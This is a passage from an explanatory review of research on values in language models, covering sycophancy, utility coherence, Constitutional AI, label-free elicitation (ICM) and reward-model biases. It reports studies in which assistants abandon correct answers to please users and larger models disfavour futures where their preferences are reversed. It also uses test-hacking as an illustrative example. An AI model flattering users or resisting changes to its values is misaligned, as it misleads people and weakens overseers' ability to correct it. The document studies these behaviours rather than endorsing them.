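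Neither kind of model consistently matched the same group across topics. The group whose views davinci matched best on a given topic was also its best match overall only 56% of the time, averaged over traits such as income and religion. For text-davinci-003, the figure was 58%. Even the tuned models, which were generally liberal, were closer to conservatives on religion. When prompted to answer as a member of a particular group, most models moved towards that group's views, but usually by a similar amount for every group, so the groups they had represented badly were still represented less well than others.

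### Agreeing with the user

Sycophancy is closer to a disposition than a survey answer is, because the model shows it while ostensibly answering a question about something else. It is one of the few behaviours that researchers have measured both before and after preference training. According to Yao and colleagues, Perez and colleagues found in 2022 that large pretrained models already tended to agree with an opinion the user had stated, and that RLHF neither increased nor removed this tendency. But in 2023 the pseudonymous researcher nostalgebraist ran one of the same tests on OpenAI's base models and found little or no sycophancy.

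Yao and colleagues trace much of this kind of disagreement to two problems of measurement. The first is that a suggestion changes an answer only if it outweighs the model's confidence. They define

$$\text{gap}=\log p(\text{own answer})-\log p(\text{suggested answer})$$

and call the amount by which a suggestion reduces the gap its push. The model can switch to the suggested answer only if the push is at least as large as the original gap. If a base model gives its own answer 0.5 and the suggested one 0.2, the gap is 0.92. If a post-trained model gives them 0.95 and 0.01, the gap is 4.55. A suggestion with a push of 2 moves both models equally but changes only the base model's answer, so a simple count of changed answers would make the post-trained model look more independent.

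The other problem is that tests of sycophancy have mixed two behaviours. Yao and colleagues measured them separately in 13 models from five families, including each family's base model. When a claim such as "I think the answer is B" came before the question, every base model moved towards B. The base models also ranked the sources of a claim in nearly the same order as their post-trained versions did, with a professor above an unreliable stranger. But much of the effect was priming, since the neutral sentence "One of the listed options is B" had between half and all of the effect of the professor's statement.

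When a user responded to a correct answer with "Are you sure? I don't think that's right," the three base models that could be tested dropped at most a fifth of their correct answers at nearly every confidence level. Most of the released assistants dropped more than half of their low-confidence correct answers and many high-confidence ones. When the user instead named a wrong alternative, post-trained models switched to it on 61% to 100% of the questions they had answered correctly. Placing the same sentence before the question changed 12% to 52% of their answers.

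The base models' deference to a claim is what one would expect of a predictor, because in ordinary text a proposed answer is more likely to be the one that follows, especially if an expert proposed it. Dropping a correct answer after an objection that gives no reason looks more like a disposition, and in these models it mostly came from post-training. It didn't always come from rewards, since the supervised fine-tuned version of Tülu 3 did this more than any later version, and preference training reduced the behaviour. Shapira and colleagues' amplification formula describes what a reward adds to an existing tendency, so it can't explain this case.

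Reinforcement learning can still make a model more sycophantic. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023) found that training a 52-billion-parameter assistant against a preference model made it more likely to change its answers to suit the user's beliefs and to slant its feedback towards the user's stated opinion. It found no clear trend in a third form of sycophancy, repeating the user's mistakes. All of Yao's main results come from models of 7 to 8 billion parameters that answered with a single letter, so they may not hold for models that reason at length before answering.

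### Coherent preferences in chat models

The most ambitious claim about values in language models concerns stable preferences. Mazeika and colleagues had 23 models choose between pairs of outcomes from a list of 500, which ranged from receiving a kayak to a 10% fall in global poverty. They usually asked each question ten times and averaged over both orders of the options. They then looked for a utility, a numerical value for each outcome, that would reproduce the choices:

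$$P(x\succ y)=\Phi\left(\frac{\mu_x-\mu_y}{\sqrt{\sigma_x^2+\sigma_y^2}}\right)$$

Here μ and σ² are the mean and variance of an outcome's utility, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Like the Bradley–Terry model, the formula gives the probability that one outcome is preferred to another, but it uses a normal curve instead of a logistic one.

A single set of utilities fitted the choices of larger models better. The largest models' preferences formed a cycle (x over y, y over z and z over x) in fewer than 1% of sampled triples, whereas random choices would do so in 25%. When asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, the largest models named the option with the highest utility more than 60% of the time. Larger models also gave lower utility to futures in which their strongest preferences had been reversed.

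For most of their experiments, Mazeika and colleagues list only chat or instruction-tuned models, so the results are not direct evidence about values before post-training. Coherence also doesn't show whose preferences the utilities describe. The instruction-tuned Llama model produced utilities for Sanders and for Trump when told to play them, and an assistant could likewise be producing the preferences of the character its developers trained it to play.

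The study's most widely reported result was that GPT-4o would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. The researchers got such figures by fitting a curve to the utility of saving N lives in each country:

$$U(N)=a\ln N+b$$

If a is the same for both countries, an exchange rate of ten to one means their values of b differ by a × ln 10, or 2.3a. If the two variances add up to 1, a model with a = 1 would choose the Japanese over an equal number of Americans 99% of the time. With a = 0.1 it would do so only 59% of the time, at the same exchange rate. An alarming rate can therefore come from a strong national bias, or from a slight one in a model whose choices hardly depend on the number of people.

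Khan and colleagues showed that the result also depends on the available answers. They had GPT-4o compare lives from 11 of the same countries on a four-point scale with no neutral option, and the model favoured some countries over others. When they added a neutral midpoint, it chose "no preference" for every pair. They ran other tests on five models, none identified as a base model. Reversing the order of an answer scale or asking for a number instead of words often shifted the answers by more than the standard deviation between countries. When the models compared job applicants' cover letters, having to explain a rating before giving it changed some of the cultural preferences they expressed.

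Mazeika and colleagues had anticipated part of this criticism. They found that GPT-4o's utilities hardly changed when they translated the questions into six other languages, reworded them or relabelled the options. They also argue that a model which always picks "A" is indifferent, and they average over both orders so that such answers count as a tie. However, all of these variations still forced the model to choose. GPT-4o can consistently favour one option when it has to choose and still report no preference when that answer is allowed. The neutral answer could be its considered judgement, or something it learned to say about human lives in post-training. Khan and colleagues didn't recalculate the exchange rates, and neither team tested what the model would do if lives depended on its choice.

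Pretraining could still be the source of these preferences. Mazeika and colleagues found that larger models had more similar utilities, even across companies, and they suggest overlapping pretraining data as the cause. Similar post-training is at least as plausible, because companies train assistants towards similar ideas of good behaviour, and many train partly on the output of other models. Liu and colleagues found that training on another model's output can spread values unnoticed. Smaller models fine-tuned only on a politically slanted model's answers to mathematics problems, or to other tasks without opinion questions, picked up some of its slant. Comparing the utilities of base models would help to decide between these explanations, but researchers would first have to get those models to choose something other than the first option.

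## Value judgements drawn from a base model without human labels

Base models can predict many human value judgements, so developers can use those predictions as preference labels instead of paying people to provide them. This works well for judgements that most people share, but badly for unusual preferences and contested questions. A developer without human labels may not notice these failures.

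### Constitutional AI

In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) trained a harmless assistant at Anthropic without human labels for harm. They wrote 16 principles and started from a model they had already trained on human labels to be helpful. Given a prompt designed to provoke a harmful answer, the model answered, criticised its answer against a randomly chosen principle, and rewrote it. The researchers then fine-tuned a pretrained model on the rewritten answers.

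This fine-tuned model wrote two responses to each of 182,831 prompts. A pretrained model, given a few worked examples, then chose between them according to one of the principles. One principle asked which response "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would more likely say". A base model is well suited to that question because it can answer by predicting what a certain kind of person would say, without having to express a preference of its own.

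Bai and colleagues used the model's probabilities as labels. If it gave response A a probability of 0.7, the reward model's loss for that pair was

$$-0.7\log\sigma(r_A-r_B)-0.3\log\sigma(r_B-r_A)$$

which is lowest when A's reward exceeds B's by log(0.7/0.3) = 0.85. A label of 1 would push the gap ever wider, however doubtful the choice. Labels in the form of probabilities gave much better results than labels of 0 or 1, probably because the model's probabilities were fairly well calibrated. When the researchers had a model reason in writing before choosing, its probabilities came out close to 0 or 1, and forcing them into the range from 40% to 60% worked best.

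The researchers combined these labels with 135,296 human comparisons for helpfulness and trained one reward model on both. Crowdworkers judged the resulting assistant less harmful than one trained on human labels for harm. However, the comparison favoured the new method, because the older human labels probably rewarded evasive answers, while the crowdworkers in the new comparison had instructions to prefer answers that engaged with the question and explained any objection. Too much training made the new assistant respond harshly or add stock reassurance, such as telling users that they were "valid, valued, and cared for".

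People still contributed a great deal to this process, including the principles, the worked examples and all the helpfulness labels. A successor, *Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI* (2023), tested a much shorter constitution and acknowledged that this leaves important normative questions to an opaque model. Later work also replaced the human helpfulness labels.

### Internal Coherence Maximization

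*Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (Wen, Ankner and colleagues, 2025) introduced Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM), an algorithm that uses a base model to label a whole dataset. Each example is a claim, such as "response A is more helpful and harmless than response B", and its label is True or False. ICM searches for a set of labels in which each one is easy to predict from the others.

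Write D for the labelled dataset, x_i for a claim and y_i for its label. The mutual-predictability score is

$$\mathcal{P}(D)=\sum_i\log p_\theta\big(y_i\mid x_i,\;D\setminus(x_i,y_i)\big)$$

Each term is the logarithm of the probability that the base model assigns to one claim's label, given every other claim with its current label, followed by the claim itself. A high total suggests that the labels follow a single rule that the model can recognise.

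Wen and colleagues illustrate the score with four statements about harmlessness, and the table shows four possible ways to label them. "Hacking unit tests" here means writing code that passes its tests without doing what it is supposed to do.

| Statement | Conventional | Reversed | Mixed | All true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lying is more harmless than honesty | False | True | False | True |
| Honesty is more harmless than lying | True | False | True | True |
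| Hacking unit tests is more harmless than writing correct code | False | True | True | True |
| Writing correct code is more harmless than hacking unit tests | True | False | False | True |

This example uses only the statements in favour of honesty and correct code, since the other two are their opposites. Suppose a model sees one of them marked True and gives the other a 0.95 chance of being True. If it sees one marked False, it gives the other only a 0.7 chance of being False, because the reversed pattern it has picked up conflicts with the ordinary meaning of "harmless". The conventional labels then score 2 × log 0.95 = −0.10 and the reversed labels 2 × log 0.7 = −0.71. The mixed labels score log 0.05 + log 0.3 = −4.20, because each label makes the other unlikely.

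The model thus links honesty to correct code without anyone telling it that the two are related. It also prefers the conventional labels to the reversed ones, entirely because of what it learned about the word "harmless" in pretraining.

The "all true" column shows why mutual predictability isn't enough. If every label in a dataset is True, each one is very easy to predict. ICM therefore also counts contradictions, using simple rules that people supply. For comparisons, the rule is that "A is better than B" and "B is better than A" cannot both be True. For mathematics, two different answers to one problem cannot both be True. The full score is

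$$U(D)=\alpha\,\mathcal{P}(D)-\mathcal{I}(D)$$

where I(D) is the number of contradictions and α is a weight that starts at 50. With this weight, the formula makes a contradiction very cheap. One contradictory pair counts twice in the sum, once in each order, and a gain of only 0.04 in total log-probability makes up for it. This probably explains why Wen and colleagues found that maximising the score still left many contradictions, and why they added a separate step to repair them.

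With 2,000 examples there are 2^2000 possible sets of labels, far too many to check, so ICM searches as follows:

1. It gives random labels to a few examples, usually eight.
2. It picks another example, favouring those that a consistency rule connects to an example already labelled, and gives it the label that the model finds most probable.
3. If this creates a contradiction, it tries every consistent combination of labels for the pair and keeps the one with the highest score.
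4. It accepts the change if the total score rises. If the score falls by δ, it accepts the change with probability exp(−δ/T).

The temperature T starts at 10 and falls during the search. A change that lowers the score by 5 has a 61% chance of being accepted at the first step and about a 2% chance at the thousandth. Accepting some bad changes early helps the search escape from a poor set of initial labels. The search can also return to an example and change its label. In a test on questions about common misconceptions, starting with entirely wrong labels lowered accuracy only moderately. Once every example has a label, the developer fine-tunes the base model on the labelled examples.

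### Coherent answers and common answers

The most coherent set of answers need not contain the most common answer to each question. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (Qiu, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which 30% of people use mayonnaise on both burgers and fries. Mustard is more popular on burgers and ketchup is more popular on fries, at 35% each, but only 17.5% of people use mustard on burgers and ketchup on fries. Mayonnaise on both is the most probable combination, although it isn't the most common choice for either food.

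Qiu and colleagues study an objective in which each answer depends only on the answers before it, so the sum is the log-probability of the whole set. ICM conditions each answer on all the others, which makes the effect stronger. In the example, mayonnaise on one food predicts mayonnaise on the other with certainty, so this pair gets the maximum score of 0. Mustard and ketchup predict each other with probability 0.5, so they score −1.39. The mayonnaise pair would still score 0 if only 1% of people chose it, as long as nobody used mayonnaise on just one of the two foods.

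Similarly, a consistent ideology held by few people might score higher than the mixture of opinions held by most, because each of its positions predicts the rest. Nothing in the score prevents this, though the search makes it less likely by building up the labels one at a time from the model's most probable answers.

Qiu and colleagues also prove a result that favours using a pretrained model for this purpose. Within a certain class of methods, the one with the best worst-case guarantee of accuracy uses the prior closest to the process that generates the correct labels. They note that this guarantee is only a lower bound and doesn't show that the method beats its rivals in practice. A model trained on a lot of human text is plausibly close to the process that generates correct labels for arithmetic, but the result applies to moral questions only if correct judgements resemble those in the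 training text, and people disagree about whether they do.

### Results with self-generated labels

Wen and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 base models on about 2,000 to 2,600 examples per task, varying the source of the labels. The tasks were to recognise correct solutions to grade-school mathematics problems, correct answers to questions about common misconceptions (the TruthfulQA benchmark), and the more helpful and harmless of two responses to a user (the Alpaca dataset). The table gives accuracy in percent on new examples.

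| Task | Correct labels | Human labels | ICM labels | Labels from GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 78.1 | – | 77.0 | 75.1 |
| TruthfulQA | 92.0 | – | 90.9 | 81.9 |
| Alpaca | – | 65.5 | 68.0 | 65.2 |

The Alpaca result is the most relevant to preference learning. The human training labels came from one annotator per pair, while the test labels were the majority vote of four. The result therefore shows that ICM predicted the majority's choice somewhat better than a model trained on individual, noisier choices. It doesn't show that the base model judged responses better than people did.

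In another test, the model had to pick which of two blog posts a man had written. ICM reached 79.7% accuracy, against 80.5% with correct labels and about 60% for human annotators. Wen and colleagues chose the task because base models are much better at it than people, and the result shows that ICM isn't limited to what annotators know. But the author's gender is a fact that leaves traces in the text, and nobody has a comparable set of correct answers for moral questions on which people are mostly wrong.

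ICM also did much better than contrast-consistent search, an earlier label-free method. That method looks for a direction in the model's activations along which contradictory statements get opposite and confident scores. It reached 53% on Alpaca and 63% on TruthfulQA, even after the researchers picked the best layer and the better of the two possible directions.

One control experiment suggests that ICM's errors are not random. Wen and colleagues added random errors to correct labels until they were exactly as accurate as ICM's. Models prompted with the corrupted labels did substantially worse than models prompted with ICM's. The researchers suspect that ICM's labels fit the model's own understanding of the task better. If so, ICM's errors are systematic, and a reward model trained on its labels will easily learn those errors.

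The largest test used Anthropic's commercial model Claude 4 Sonnet. Its base model labelled 5,000 pairs of responses by whether one was "more helpful, harmless, and honest" than the other. To make this feasible with long conversations, the researchers fine-tuned the model on part of the labelled data and had it relabel the rest, instead of fitting all the examples into one prompt. They trained a reward model on the resulting labels and used it to train an assistant by reinforcement learning. For comparison, they trained another assistant using a reward model trained on production-quality human labels.

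The reward model that Anthropic used for Claude 4 Opus, rather than human raters, scored the two assistants about equally on average. The one trained without human labels scored higher on chat and safety and lower on mathematics and code, and on chat it learned 2.5 times as fast.

The results for ICM are less favourable on reward model accuracy. The reward model built on Claude 3.5 Haiku, a weaker model, was slightly more accurate when trained on 5,000 self-labelled pairs than on 5,000 human-labelled ones. The one built on Claude 4 Sonnet was more accurate on average with human labels, and reached 66% on two difficult test sets (one of them in mathematics) on which most of the other reward models did little better than guessing. Wen and colleagues expect methods without human labels to overtake human supervision as models improve, but here only the stronger model did better with human labels.

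Self-labelling was more useful when human labels were scarce. With Claude 4 Sonnet, a reward model trained on 5,000 self-labelled pairs was 6% more accurate than one trained on 512 human-labelled pairs.

The training data for Claude's base model probably also included many conversations with earlier assistants, along with discussions of what makes an assistant helpful, harmless and honest. The 5,000 pairs needed no human labels, but some of the knowledge behind the model's choices may have come indirectly from human labels for earlier models.

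### Salience

Wen and colleagues also designed a task on which ICM was bound to fail. They imagined a user who loves poems about the sun and built pairs of poems in which only one mentioned it. They asked the base model only which poem was better. The correct answer was always the poem that mentioned the sun, and ICM did no better than guessing.

The model has the concept of the sun and could have picked out the poems that mention it if asked, but it had no evidence that this user meant "mentions the sun" by "better". Wen and colleagues describe such a concept as not salient to the model. Salience is how readily a model defaults to a concept when the task doesn't specify which one is meant, so it depends on the prompt and the other examples as well as on the model's knowledge.

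Without labels, a developer can draw only some values out of a base model. "Harmless" works because the model already associates the word with roughly the judgement that most annotators would make. A hospital that wants its assistant to be unusually blunt with doctors and unusually gentle with patients can't expect the word "better" to convey that. It could write the preference into the prompt, as Constitutional AI does with its principles, but many preferences are hard to put into words.

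### How much the algorithm contributes

In *Eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques* (January 2026), Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues investigated which parts of ICM matter. They measured how far each simpler method closed the accuracy gap between a base model with no examples in its prompt and the same model with many correctly labelled examples.

Adding a few randomly labelled examples to the prompt closed between 53% and 93% of the gap. On Alpaca, a single randomly labelled example brought the model within one percentage point of its accuracy with correctly labelled examples. On mathematics, random labels raised accuracy to no more than about 61%, compared with 68% for correct labels.

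Random labels contain no information about which responses are better, so the examples must have helped by showing the model the kind of question and how to answer it. This makes ICM seem less important but the base model more impressive, since the model already had almost everything it needed to rank the Alpaca responses once the task was clear.

Part of the original gap may also have come from a formatting mistake. Wen and colleagues ended their prompts with a space. Llama models normally treat the space before a word as part of the word, so after a prompt that ends in a space they tend to predict a number. When Shrivastava and colleagues removed the space, accuracy improved slightly without examples and more with randomly labelled examples.

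A simple combination of bootstrapping and removing contradictions did nearly as well as correct labels. In bootstrapping, the model labels some examples, and those labels go into the prompt for the next batch. After each round, the researchers removed contradictions by keeping the label the model was more confident in. Together these steps closed 83% to 100% of the gap. Fine-tuning on the resulting labels closed 91% to 99% of the corresponding gap between an untrained model and one fine-tuned on correct labels. The method doesn't calculate mutual predictability, though each round of bootstrapping probably increases it.

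Correct labels began to outperform the methods without labels when Shrivastava and colleagues increased the training data from about 2,000 examples to about 30,000. Accuracy with correct labels rose by around ten percentage points, while most of the methods without labels didn't improve and some fell to between 50% and 55%. They didn't run ICM on the larger datasets, so it might have done better than the simple methods. They think that the larger training runs with correct labels taught the models something new, and that self-generated labels cannot do this. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (2026) states the same limit for any reward that comes only from a model's own probabilities.

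They also had trouble reproducing ICM, even though they used the published code and confirmed the settings with the original researchers. On Alpaca, label accuracy rose to about 75% and then fell to about 46% before the search had covered all 256 examples. On the blog posts, it reached about 65% and then fell to about 60%. Other researchers told them of similar problems. However, a member of the original team had replicated the main findings with separate code and a different base model.

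Qiu and colleagues found a similar instability in their own search. Over 40 rounds, a small Llama model's accuracy on mathematics problems rose from 25% to 36% on average, but accuracy in the best round, typically around the twentieth, averaged 46%. To stop at the best round, a developer would have to check the answers, which requires labels.

Another problem with the high score on TruthfulQA is that the consistency rule for that benchmark used the correct labels, because it required all the false answers to a question to share one label. For example, one question asks for the biggest European city that doesn't host its country's government, and the wrong answers include London, Rome and Moscow. If the model recognised that London was wrong, the rule could make it mark the others wrong too. The score of 90.9% is therefore probably too high, and the result on Alpaca, where the rule contains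 no information about the answers, is better evidence.

### When another concept is more salient

The benchmarks in these studies are easy in one important respect, because the concept that the researchers wanted was also the most salient one. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when another concept is more salient. Instead of ICM, they used bootstrapping, which produces labels of similar accuracy with much less compute. They also tested several methods that read a score from the model's activations.

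In one experiment, a model had to tell correct solutions to mathematics problems from incorrect ones, and the prompt said that a character agreed with one of the two solutions, chosen at random. This remark lowered the accuracy of most methods by more than ten percentage points. Adding punctuation to one solution usually changed accuracy by less than five points, and changing the tense usually changed it by less than two. The researchers suggest that agreement is more salient to the model than punctuation or tense.

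A more worrying result came from LIAR, a set of political statements rated by professional fact-checkers. The researchers selected labels for factual correctness and political leaning that were unrelated to each other. With a prompt about political leaning, every method's answers matched the leaning labels better than the correctness labels. With a prompt about whether the statements were true, nearly every method's answers still matched the leaning labels better. The only exceptions were methods that combined many directions in the model's activations.

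The ICM formula suggests why this could happen. Suppose that, after reading the other labelled statements, a model can predict a label based on political leaning with probability 0.9, but a label based on truth with probability only 0.65, because each statement's truth depends on separate facts. Over 1,000 statements, labels based on leaning would score 1,000 × log 0.9 = −105, and labels based on truth would score −431. The instruction to judge truth would have to shift the model's predictions a great deal to overcome that difference.

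The same thing happened with comments from news sites. When the prompt asked whether a comment was sexually explicit, the labels from every method except bootstrapping matched toxicity about as well as they matched sexual explicitness, or better. In both experiments the researchers used a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, and a larger model might follow the prompt more closely.

Canavan and colleagues also mixed mathematics problems with political claims about what ought to happen. They wanted confident answers on the mathematics and scores near the middle for the political claims. No method without labels for the task achieved this, and most gave answers about as confident on the political claims as on the mathematics. *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026), their summary of the study, reports that bootstrapping ended up marking all the politically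 liberal answers as correct.

This outcome is unsurprising, because ICM must label every claim either true or false. A contested claim whose label the model predicts with a probability of 0.5 lowers the score by 0.69. If the model instead takes one side throughout and can predict each label with a probability of 0.9, each label lowers the score by only 0.11. The score therefore favours consistently taking one side. Liu and colleagues' fine-tuning experiments suggest that base models have learned which political opinions go together, which would make a consistent side easy to find.

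Rare cases were also difficult. The researchers had models distinguish malicious sequences of computer commands from safe ones after training on sets in which 99% or 100% of the examples were safe. They scored each method by how often it ranked a safe sequence above a malicious one, so guessing would score 50%. No method without labels exceeded 75%. Training on an easy, unrelated task with correct labels reached 87% with a 70-billion-parameter model but only 67% with the smaller one. The researchers also tried combining easy labelled data with unsupervised methods and pooling many unsupervised predictors. Each approach helped in some tests, but neither was reliable.

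A developer may not discover such failures before using the labels, because the labels would be consistent, the model would assign them high confidence, and the reward model would learn them easily. Any argument that relies on pretrained values depends heavily on whether the most salient concept in the model is the one its developers intend.

### Moral benchmarks

In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models*, Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei applied ICM to morality, using four base models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. On a sample of 2,024 everyday judgements from the Commonsense Norm Bank, such as whether it is polite to quit a job without notice, ICM's labels were at least 81% accurate for every model. The chat versions of the same models were less accurate, even with human-labelled examples in the prompt. Fine-tuning on ICM's labels worked about as well as fine-tuning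 on human labels, or slightly better.

Results on the ETHICS benchmark varied by question type. The figures below show percentage accuracy for two of the models, first without examples and then with ICM.

| Type of question | Llama, 8 billion | Mistral, 7 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Commonsense morality | 65 → 86 | 67 → 96 |
| Which situation is more pleasant | 52 → 60 | 49 → 60 |

The pleasantness questions in ETHICS test utilitarian judgement, and Alizadeh and colleagues attribute the low scores to the difficulty of weighing consequences. The questions may also be hard because the options differ little in pleasantness. In one example, both options describe an afternoon of hide-and-seek with a younger brother, who giggles and smiles in one and gets tired enough to nap without whining in the other. A model that has learned what most people condemn may be much worse at judging small differences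 in how much they enjoy things.

The study also tested social bias with 8,094 statements that people of a particular group have, or should have, some human right. Base models failed to affirm the right in 11.97% of cases, chat models in 9.85% and ICM in 4.1%. ICM's much lower rate doesn't establish that it is less biased, because a model that answered "True" to every statement would make no errors. Mutual predictability favours giving every example the same label, a weakness that Wen and colleagues had to correct. Some of the statements are also ambiguous. "Women have the right to equal pay" can be read as a description of the law, which would make it false in some countries. All the models made fewer errors when the statements said "should have".

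The results on the Norm Bank and ETHICS are decent evidence that base models can reproduce widely shared moral judgements without labels for the task. They are weak evidence for ICM in particular, because the comparison didn't include base models given a few randomly labelled examples. Both benchmarks had also been public for years, so the models may have seen some of the answers in pretraining. High accuracy on such benchmarks shows only that the models predicted the crowdworkers' judgements.

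### The human decisions that remain

Later evidence supports the base model's contribution more strongly than it supports ICM. Given a short task description and a few examples of the format, a base model can usefully label whether a response is helpful or an action is ordinarily wrong. Those labels can replace a few thousand human ones when the intended concept is salient and most people agree about it. The evidence doesn't support using them alone for contested political questions, minority preferences or cases where a popular belief is mistaken.

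Even when no person labels an example, people decide which comparisons a model learns from, and this can determine what it learns to reward. Li, Fan and colleagues (2026) demonstrated this with reward models for image descriptions in *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling*. They took captions from the web and automatically made worse versions, for instance by changing a red fence to a blue one. They then trained a single new layer on top of a frozen model to score the original caption higher. The reward model built on the largest frozen model outperformed GPT-4o by 6.6 percentage points on one benchmark, but the frozen models had been through instruction tuning, so the result can't be attributed to pretraining alone.

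Li and colleagues then trained two such layers on different halves of the altered captions, divided by whether another image model could detect the change. Both layers reached similar accuracy on the benchmark, but their scores for recognising descriptions of things that weren't in the image differed by 6.4 points. In another version, the worse captions came from a language model instead of small edits. That reward model did worse than chance on one benchmark, apparently because it had learned to recognise who wrote a caption. In both cases, the researchers' choice of examples affected what was learned, though they had given no instruction about authorship.

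*Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) reports that reward models trained without any labels can also compete with supervised ones at judging individual steps of reasoning. On reasoning tasks, a developer can at least check some final answers afterwards. For values, Wen and colleagues propose combining ICM with Constitutional AI. People would write the principles, ICM would label which response follows each principle better, and people would check that the model interprets the principles as intended.

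That check needs far fewer labels than training does. On the LIAR statements, political leaning was unrelated to truth, so labels based on it would be right about half the time. Comparing those labels with reliable human labels on a random sample of 100 statements would estimate their accuracy to within about ten percentage points, which is enough to distinguish them from labels that are 80% accurate. However, the check only works where people can recognise the right answer, and the main reason for developing these methods is to obtain judgements beyond human ability.

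## Value biases that reward models inherit from their base models

Reward models trained on the same human comparisons can still differ in which answers they rate highly, because each keeps some biases of the language model it started from. The clearest evidence comes from one-word answers, which are few enough for researchers to score them all.

### Scoring every one-word answer

Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) introduced exhaustive token search in *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*. They took the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and had a reward model score every token in its vocabulary as the answer. There are about 256,000 tokens for a reward model built on Google's Gemma 2 and 128,000 for one built on Meta's Llama 3, including word fragments, computer code and emoji. Sorting the scores ranks the whole vocabulary, so the researchers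 don't have to guess in advance which words will matter.

They applied the method to ten leading open reward models. One developer had used the same preference data to train two of these, one built on Gemma and the other on Llama. The Gemma-based model scored variants of "love" highest, followed closely by "wonder" and "hope". The Llama-based model scored "freedom" highest and ranked "opportunity" and "discovery" highly, although "LOVE" in capitals came fourth.

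The base model accounts for only part of such a ranking. Both of these reward models gave some of their lowest scores to words for minority groups, and the researchers think this is because those words appear mostly in rejected responses in the preference data. Across all ten models, the choice of base model explained about a quarter of the variation in how similar the rankings were. Its effect was no longer statistically clear once the analysis included each model's place on a public leaderboard. But three of the four Gemma-based models held the top three places in the group, and ten models are too few to separate the effect of the base model from that of leaderboard place.

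### Agency and communion

In the 2026 study that also compared value words in base models, Christian and colleagues measured the contrast between "love" and "freedom" using a dictionary in which psychologists have sorted words into agency (such as "success" and "skills") and communion (such as "friends" and "family"). The same ten reward models, six built on Llama and four on Gemma, scored these words as answers to 54 prompts. Half of the prompts asked for the best thing and half for the worst, in various wordings.

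When the prompt asked for something good, the Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than the Gemma-based ones did, and the Gemma-based models ranked communion words higher. The pattern reversed when the prompt asked for something bad. The averages differed by 0.40 to 0.43 standard deviations (Cohen's d), so the two families' rankings overlap a great deal. If the rankings followed normal curves with equal spread, a ranking drawn at random from the family with the stronger leaning would be higher than one from the other family about 61% of the time.

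The Llama-based models favor agency only relative to the Gemma-based models. On average, the ten highest-scoring tokens included 3.7 communion words and 2.3 agency words in the Llama-based models, and five communion words and no agency words in the Gemma-based models.

A second dictionary, based on a theory of moral intuitions, gave less consistent results. With positive prompts, the Llama-based models ranked words about authority and fairness higher, and the Gemma-based models ranked words about care, loyalty and sanctity higher. Only the difference for care clearly reversed with negative prompts. For authority, loyalty and sanctity, the same family ranked the words higher whether the prompt asked for the best thing or the worst, so its reward models may give those words higher scores in any context.

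### Tracing the leaning to the language models

The pretrained versions of Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B already differ in this way in their word probabilities. Christian and colleagues found a somewhat stronger version of the same pattern in the instruction-tuned models, so Google's and Meta's post-training didn't create the difference, though it may have strengthened it.

To find out which words separate the two families most, without a dictionary, the researchers used the log-ratio reward that exists for any two models. In the notation used so far, the reward for which Llama would be the best attainable model, with Gemma as the reference, is

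$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{Llama}}(y|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{Gemma}}(y|x)}+c(x)$$

where c(x) is the same for every answer to a prompt. (The paper's own statement of the training objective uses β for the inverse of the penalty's weight.) Changing β only stretches the scale, so it can be set to 1.

The plain log-ratio is a poor guide to behaviour because it can be huge for tokens that neither model would ever produce. Suppose a scrap of computer code has a probability of 10⁻¹² under Gemma and 10⁻⁸ under Llama. Its log-ratio is 9.2. If "Freedom" has a probability of 0.05 under Gemma and 0.40 under Llama, its log-ratio is only 2.1, although this is a difference that users would notice. The researchers therefore multiplied the log-ratio by the token's average probability under the two models:

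$$s(y)=\frac{p+q}{2}\,\log\frac{q}{p}$$

Here p is the probability under Gemma and q is the probability under Llama. The scrap of code now scores about 0.00000005 and "Freedom" scores 0.47. The weighted score is no longer a reward for which Llama would be optimal, but it identifies the differences that affect what the models write.

As a check, they fine-tuned a copy of Gemma to answer such questions with one of ten words about authority, including "obedience" and "hierarchy". The weighted score comparing the original with the copy ranked exactly those ten words highest. This was an easy test because the copy answered every test prompt with one of the ten, so it doesn't establish that the score would detect a subtle shift.

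For the "greatest thing" question, "Freedom" had the highest weighted score of any token in the comparison between the small instruction-tuned Gemma and Llama models. "Love" had the second-lowest, after the asterisks that open bold type, so the models differed even more in formatting than in values. The researchers then compared three sizes of Gemma 2 with seven Llama 3 models of 1 to 70 billion parameters. "Freedom" scored above "Love" in all 21 comparisons, and the gap generally grew with the size of either model. This also answers the objection that model size could explain the differences in the survey of ten reward models, where most of the Gemma-based models were much larger than the Llama-based ones.

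### Training on identical data

Public reward models differ in many ways besides their base model, so Christian and colleagues trained their own from the instruction-tuned Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B, using the same preference pairs, loss and training settings for both. They used two separate datasets, one of about 77,000 pairs and one from which they took subsets of 13,000 to 106,000 pairs. They tested the models on the vocabulary repeatedly during training.

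With the 77,000 pairs, the gap between the two reward models narrowed over roughly the first third of training and then stayed about the same. The models moved towards each other, with the Gemma-based one ranking "choice" higher and "neighbors" lower, and the Llama-based one ranking "families" higher and "accuracy" lower. Repeated data can't be why the gap stopped narrowing, because training made two passes through the pairs and the models were still on the first.

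More data narrowed the gap between Llama and Gemma, and the source of the data made little difference. Removing most of the gap took about 100,000 pairs. But a clear gap remained in two reward models that another team had trained on more than 630,000 pairs. That team's method keeps the language model's original output layer and penalises changes that would damage its ability to write text. The method itself may therefore preserve the base model's leaning, in which case the remaining gap reflects the method more than the limits of data.

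Results from Qwen, the third family tested, are the strongest evidence against the idea that more data solves the problem. A reward model built on Qwen2.5 3B favoured communion even more strongly than the Gemma-based one. The gap between it and the other models did not shrink during training on the 77,000 pairs and may have grown, and it remained after training on 106,000.

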